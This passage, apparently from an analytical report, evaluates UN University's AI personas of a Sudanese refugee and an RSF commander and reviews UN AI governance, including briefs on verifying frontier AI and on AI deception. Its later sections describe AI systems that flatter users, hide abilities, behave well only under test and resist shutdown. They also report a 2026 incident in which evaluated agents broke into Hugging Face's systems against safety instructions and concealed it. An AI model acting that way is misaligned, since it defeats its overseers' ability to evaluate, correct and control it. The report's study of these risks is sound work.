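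| Source of the questions | Date | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance survey | February 2021 | 3 | 2 |
| Nutrition survey | November 2021 | 4 | 2 |
| UNHCR survey of new arrivals | October 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| Norwegian Refugee Council report | January 2025 | 8 | 8 |

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because twelve of the questions call for a yes or a no, and the correct answer to ten of them is yes. A program that always answered yes would have got ten right, while Amina got eight. Two of its four mistakes were failures to give a clear answer, about anaemia and measles vaccination. In the other two, it said that it had been to school, though 77 per cent of the women surveyed had not, and that its children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, though 54 per cent of households reported the opposite.

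Amina got the other eight questions right, but the marking was generous. One question was about which of four dangers refugees had met on their journey. The most common was physical assault, and Amina named three of the four. Six of the eight questions from the Norwegian Refugee Council cover only three facts, each twice. In both answers about who lives in the camp, Amina said that nearly 90 per cent were women and children, which sounds more like an aid report than a refugee. Albrecht acknowledges that the language model may have been trained on the survey results, because developers do not fully disclose their training data.

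Part of the test was unfair because it used two 2021 surveys, while Amina represents someone who fled the war that began in 2023. In a conversation quoted in 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, Amina gave June 2023 as the date of its escape. Three of the four mistakes were on questions from those surveys, and refugees who arrived later might have answered them differently.

The main problem is that one persona gives one answer where a survey gives a distribution, and a larger test would not change that. In the food assistance survey, 58 per cent of respondents had borrowed money and 42 per cent had not. Amina's "yes" counts as correct, but an aid agency would also need to know about the 42 per cent. Even a persona with a perfect score would leave out everyone who gave a minority answer, much as repeated training on model output loses rare cases.

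Albrecht warns readers to treat the results with caution because the sample is small and the personas may answer the same question differently each time. He also published every question and answer, so outsiders can find these weaknesses.

### How Abdalla negotiated

Albrecht did not test Abdalla numerically. In a simulated negotiation over aid convoys to the city of El Fasher, Abdalla first insisted on military escorts. It then welcomed a monitoring system without soldiers and proposed joint inspection teams of RSF members and neutral observers. Albrecht considered this mixture of resistance and conditional cooperation typical of armed groups.

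That may be so, but he did not compare the conversation with a real negotiation. Abdalla also claimed to be committed to protecting civilians, although Human Rights Watch has accused the RSF of crimes against humanity. When Albrecht had the two personas talk to each other, Abdalla praised Amina's call for safe spaces for women. Albrecht found their agreement surprising and suggested that such dialogues could reveal common ground. A simpler explanation is that chatbots tend to be agreeable. A negotiator who practised on Abdalla might expect far more cooperation than a real commander would offer, and Albrecht warns that a wrong model of the other side could lead to bad tactics.

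### Speaking for refugees

Albrecht's best argument for Amina is that where nobody can conduct a survey, answers from a persona "may be better than no data at all". During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016 in West Africa, interviews were slow and dangerous. Real surveys also have flaws, because untrained interpreters distort answers and people may tell aid workers whatever seems likely to bring help.

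But an agency that could build Amina would already have dozens of surveys and reports, and its staff could read them or search them with an ordinary AI tool that cites its sources. The persona adds a face and a voice, which may make the material more engaging but may also make a guess sound like testimony. It would be least reliable after a sudden outbreak, when Albrecht would most want to use it, because the documents would contain little about how people were responding and nobody could check its guesses against real answers.

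When UNU-CPR presented the personas at a workshop in May 2025, humanitarian workers and other specialists objected that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Others feared that the personas would reinforce biases or play down real suffering. Albrecht reported these criticisms in a blog post, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025), and replied that the research was "not proposing these technologies as ready solutions" but was meant to start a discussion before commercial developers settled the matter. He also wrote that personas should complement contact with refugees, not replace it.

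This is a fair description of a small pilot, but the working paper goes further, suggesting that persona surveys could sometimes replace older methods where the risks are high and that Amina's answers could help aid agencies quickly make a case to donors. It recommends that any adoption begin with pilot projects.

Albrecht wants refugee-led organisations from Darfur to have the power to approve or change a persona like Amina. That would address the risk of exclusion that De Wilde's committee had identified a year earlier. But he names no such organisation in his acknowledgements, and Amina was already open to the public. United Nations University's *AI agents in humanitarian action* lists workshop speakers from the UN, humanitarian work, the US military and Meta, and identifies none of them as a refugee.

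Amina is a poor substitute for a survey under the 2023 brief's advice to use real data where possible. Only months before the paper came out, researchers had questioned refugees arriving in Chad, and Albrecht needed real refugees' answers to check Amina's. Abdalla is easier to defend, because mediators cannot practise on a real commander and already rehearse with colleagues playing the part. To show that the chatbot is better than a colleague, UNU-CPR would need people who have negotiated with the RSF to judge both.

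## UNU's advice to the United Nations on AI governance and frontier models

UNU-CPR researchers have also advised the UN on how to govern AI. In 2023 they proposed a new international system, and since then they have drafted briefs for the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, including two on advanced AI. One covers how outsiders could check claims about frontier AI (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones), and the other covers AI systems that deceive people.

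### The 2023 proposal

Guterres announced an advisory body on AI in August 2023. The following month, UNU-CPR published a note to inform the UN's work, *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, in which Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues (2023) argued that countries cannot regulate AI separately because its risks cross borders. They had discussed the subject with more than 30 academics and UN officials at a workshop in July. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Marwala for his comments, along with Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy.

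The note proposes a system that combines features of the UN's civil aviation agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. A binding convention would set general principles, and more detailed standards under it could change with the technology. Scientists would assess AI more often than the IPCC assesses the climate. An assembly of all member states would meet every one to three years and elect a governing council. Companies and civil society groups could contribute to meetings but not vote.

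Fournier-Tombs and colleagues left four decisions to policymakers: how to keep rules up to date, how to involve companies and civil society, how to fit global rules with national and regional ones, and which kinds of AI to cover, including whether to cover military uses. They are most useful on the first, where they propose keeping the convention stable while working groups revise the standards on a regular schedule. This answers the common assumption that rules for a fast-changing technology must be vague and voluntary. The note does not explain why the countries that lead in AI would agree to a binding convention.

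### What the UN adopted

The High-level Advisory Body on AI began work in October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fournier-Tombs became its research lead and coordinated research for the members, according to UNU's announcement, *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body*. UNU Macau's AI conference in April 2024 was one of the Body's many consultations.

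*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, compared seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. It recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It listed UNU among the organisations that could lend staff to the office. The seven recommendations did not include the working group on synthetic data that Marwala and his co-authors had requested in 2023.

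On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created two of the seven, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, and its role is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026). In December, UNU-CPR published *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (United Nations University, 2025), a policy brief on expert consensus. The Panel released its preliminary report in early July 2026, and governments met in Geneva for the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. Marwala gave press interviews there about lawmakers' understanding of AI.

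| UNU-CPR note, 2023 | Advisory Body, 2024 | UN by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding convention | Not recommended | None |
| Governing council that approves standards | Not recommended | None |
| Scientific assessment every year or more often | Panel with an annual report | Panel with an annual report |
| Assembly of all states, with votes | Policy dialogue twice a year | Global Dialogue |

The scientific panel is the closest match, but it is poor evidence of UNU's influence because Fournier-Tombs and colleagues themselves listed IPCC-style assessments among the ideas already circulating in 2023. Fournier-Tombs's move to the Advisory Body gave UNU's ideas a plausible route into the report, though the body's members, not its research staff, were responsible for the recommendations. The much more ambitious idea of a binding convention went no further.

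The Advisory Body defended its lighter approach by citing the practical difficulty of building large international institutions. It added that if the risks became more acute, the UN might need "harder functions" such as monitoring, verification and enforcement. Nine months later, the Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on how verification might work.

### UNU's work for the Scientific Advisory Board

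The Board, which Guterres created in August 2023, has eight outside scientists and seven members from within the UN. Its terms of reference reserve those seven seats for the chief scientists of five UN agencies, the technology envoy and the Rector of UNU. Marwala therefore sits on the Board because he is Rector, and the next Rector should take over the seat.

An earlier board, which sat from 2014 to 2016, had its secretariat in Paris and little contact with daily decisions in New York. It advised UN leaders mainly through an annual report and a yearly retreat with the Secretary-General. The new board's secretariat is in the Secretary-General's own office, and UNU-CPR leads the research. The United Nations' *Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme* (2025) budgets $2.14 million to the end of 2027, including $1.27 million for UNU. The planned research team consists of a research lead, one full-time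 researcher and an administrator.

UNU drafted all nine briefs that the Board completed in 2025, three more than planned, according to the United Nations' *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026). Their subjects include deep-sea mining, quantum computing and the biology of ageing. The Secretary-General's office reviews the drafts for risks, arranges peer review through scientific networks and distributes the finished briefs. The office's staff reported difficulty in raising money, convening the Board regularly and finding a diverse enough group of experts for the early discussions.

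Board members set the topics on the Secretary-General's advice. Each brief gives the Board's own assessment and does not represent the views of the UN or UNU. UNU can take credit for the research and drafting, but not for the conclusions. The verification brief does not attribute any part to Marwala.

### Four ways to check a developer's claims

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 13 June 2025, starts from the danger of an AI arms race. If two countries cannot tell how advanced the other's AI is, each may assume the worst and rush its own development. Verification would let one party confirm another's claims about its AI, ideally without learning its secrets.

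Researchers do not yet understand the inner workings of frontier models well enough to prove anything about a model to a rival by looking inside it. Outsiders can more easily check facts about how a developer built and tested a model, such as how much computing it used, where the computers were, where the training data came from and whether the developer ran the safety tests it had promised.

The Board describes four routes. A company might claim that it trained a model below an agreed size and ran a set of safety tests on it.

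- Human auditors could inspect the company's records and question its staff, if the company gave them access.
- Software could keep a log of the training, protected by cryptography so that later changes would be hard to hide.
- Hardware could measure the work that the chips had done and vouch for the measurement.
- Employees with legal protection as whistleblowers could confirm the claim or report that it was false.

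Governments have so far relied mostly on rules and institutions, including requirements that developers report on their own models. The Board considers self-reporting useful but no substitute for outside checks.

### Why computing power is easiest to check

Most of the brief is about computing power, or "compute", which frontier AI needs in enormous amounts. The compute used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Frontier AI also requires large data centres, which are much harder to hide than data or algorithms. Outsiders can count chips and measure their electricity use. Suppliers can refuse to provide chips, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it has been copied. Few companies are involved, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

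Under the Board's most practical proposal, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the computing power would confirm that notification before granting access to enough chips to train the model. At first this would apply only to very large training runs, to spare smaller developers. It could later become a licensing system, in which only certified developers from participating countries could rent computing power at that scale. The Board compares computing providers to banks, which must check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering.

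The Board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no separate provider could check them. A fixed size limit would also go out of date, because better algorithms let later models match earlier ones with less computing. The scheme would reveal who was training a large model, but not whether the finished model was safe. It would work best as an early warning of which models governments should examine more closely.

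### Hardware methods and secrecy

Checks built into the chips could reveal more. They would be especially useful between rivals who cannot agree on an auditor, since a chip could confirm a fact about a training run without revealing other details. Experts disagree about whether this can be done. The most optimistic estimate in the brief is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic is that it is impossible.

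Some of this disagreement may be about which adversaries the chips must withstand. A mechanism good enough to check a company might fail against a government with the skill and money to take the hardware apart. The optimistic estimate is a small sum for a large AI developer, so a serious attempt would be a cheap way to find out who is right. Even if the technology worked, installing it on enough of the world's computers would take several years, so the Board recommends starting with software records and self-reporting.

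Governments may resist even simple checks, because the location or size of a data centre can itself be a military secret. The Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff", a version of the conflict that Marwala discusses in his book on balancing. The brief goes further than the book by describing specific ways to reduce the conflict:

- With confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, an evaluator could run secret test questions on a company's secret model. Both sides would inspect the code beforehand and learn only the result. The Board warns that this is unlikely to withstand every state's capabilities.
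- Tamper-detecting meters could record a data centre's power use and the traffic between its chips, but not what the chips were computing.
- Future chips might confirm any property of a computation without revealing anything else.
- Rival countries could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for the most sensitive work.

The first two are closest to use. The neutral data centre needs less new technology than the future chips, but much more political trust.

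The Board consulted experts including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several researchers who had already written on verification, among them Miles Brundage and Robert Trager. They knew the subject well, though people who have spent years on an idea may be more hopeful about it than others. The brief includes the view that hardware methods are impossible, which suggests that the drafters did not simply adopt the optimists' position.

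Since June 2025 the brief has had more effect on discussion than on policy. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cited it in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which recommends verification as a way to turn voluntary principles into credible action. The Board suggested it might examine other verification methods in future briefs, but its next brief on AI was about deception. No UN body has set up a reporting system for computing providers, and neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can inspect a developer.

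### The brief on AI deception

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception*, published on 19 March 2026, defines AI deception as misleading people or other systems about what an AI system "knows, intends, or can do". This excludes ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving the wrong date for a treaty because it learned the wrong date. It is closer to deception if the chatbot gives the right date when asked neutrally but agrees with a user who insists on the wrong one, because the system can evidently produce the right answer. Researchers can use such comparisons to study deception without settling whether a machine has intentions.

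The Board includes such flattery in its definition, along with hiding abilities, appearing well behaved during tests, concealing reasoning and misleading others strategically. Researchers have observed deceptive behaviour in specialised and general-purpose models. Behaving well only under test is far more serious than flattery, which gives users bad advice, because it undermines the evidence that developers use to decide whether to release a model.

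The brief gives several causes of deception, none of which requires a programmer to intend it. Developers may accidentally reward deception, for instance by training a model on ratings from people who prefer to hear that they are right. Deception may also help a system succeed at its task, as bluffing did for the card players in Marwala's 2007 experiment. A system may have an incentive to avoid correction or shutdown, or it may learn deceptive patterns from its training data.

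The Board worries most that people could lose control of AI systems that mislead their evaluators. It also expects deceptive AI to worsen misinformation, political polarisation and social instability. The evidence for deceptive behaviour in existing models is stronger than the evidence for these wider effects, which depend on how people use the systems and how well institutions respond.

Researchers have three main ways to detect deception by an AI model: analysing what it writes, testing its behaviour from outside and inspecting its internal workings. The Board concludes that none is sufficient alone. Text may not reflect the process that produced it, tests cover only some situations, and researchers can interpret only part of a model's internal activity. Using all three makes it more likely that one will catch what the others miss, but it cannot prove that a model is honest.

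This finding also limits what verification can achieve. Confidential computing could prove that a model got a certain score on a safety test, but the score would be misleading if the model behaves differently outside the test.

The Board therefore also recommends that developers improve training incentives, use methods that reward truthfulness, and limit what systems can do or access without human involvement. It warns that systems may adapt to some of these measures. Limits on access are probably the most dependable, since they can reduce the damage from a deceptive system even if nobody has detected the deception. They also make AI less useful, so companies competing for customers will be tempted to relax them. That is a good argument for the shared evaluation standards and international cooperation that the Board wants before more deceptive systems come into wide use.

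The Board's first podcast episode, UN Interviews' *What happens when AI learns to lie?* (May 2026), was about deceptive AI. Adam Day of UNU-CPR co-hosted it, and its guests included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the Board and co-chairs the Scientific Panel.

### The 2026 incident and criticism of the Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also warned of deceptive behaviour and weak oversight in its preliminary report in July, according to Pakistan Today's *UN panel warns AI could pose catastrophic risks* (2026). That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel examined the case in its first thematic brief, which it summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

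The Panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. It found that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The Panel's warning supports the Board's March warning with a case that Bengio said happened "in a real system, not a laboratory". But the two warnings are not fully independent, because Bengio belongs to both groups.

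The incident also shows how quickly the UN's priorities have changed. In May 2024 the Advisory Body's survey asked 348 experts how much they worried that each of 14 harms would become substantially worse over the next 18 months. Damage to reliable information was rated near the top, while unintended autonomous actions by AI systems and unintended interactions between them were the two lowest. A UN programme built around those answers would have neglected the problem the Panel chose for its first brief, although the incident does not prove the experts wrong, because it happened after the 18 months had passed.

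The Panel published its assessment on 21 September, within months of the incident, which answers the common objection that the UN is too slow for AI. The objection that the UN lacks power is harder to answer, because the Panel can recommend independent scrutiny of AI agents but cannot require a company to accept it. The Advisory Body said in 2024 that stronger institutions could follow if the risks grew. The Panel reports that they have, so governments now have more reason to reconsider the monitoring and verification that the Advisory Body left for later.

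Critics have also questioned the Panel's independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. The Panel should disclose its members' funding in detail, because it relies almost entirely on its credibility to persuade governments. The ties do not show that its findings are wrong, and its September brief was unflattering to OpenAI.

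Ahmed criticises the Panel, not UNU. The Scientific Advisory Board's programme pays for UNU's drafting. Its 2025 report lists two donors, the Italian foundation Compagnia di San Paolo ($1 million) and Quebec's research fund ($200,000). The report also mentions a progress meeting with an unnamed "private sector partner", which may be the foundation. Since UNU drafts advice on regulating companies, the programme's managers should say who the partner is.
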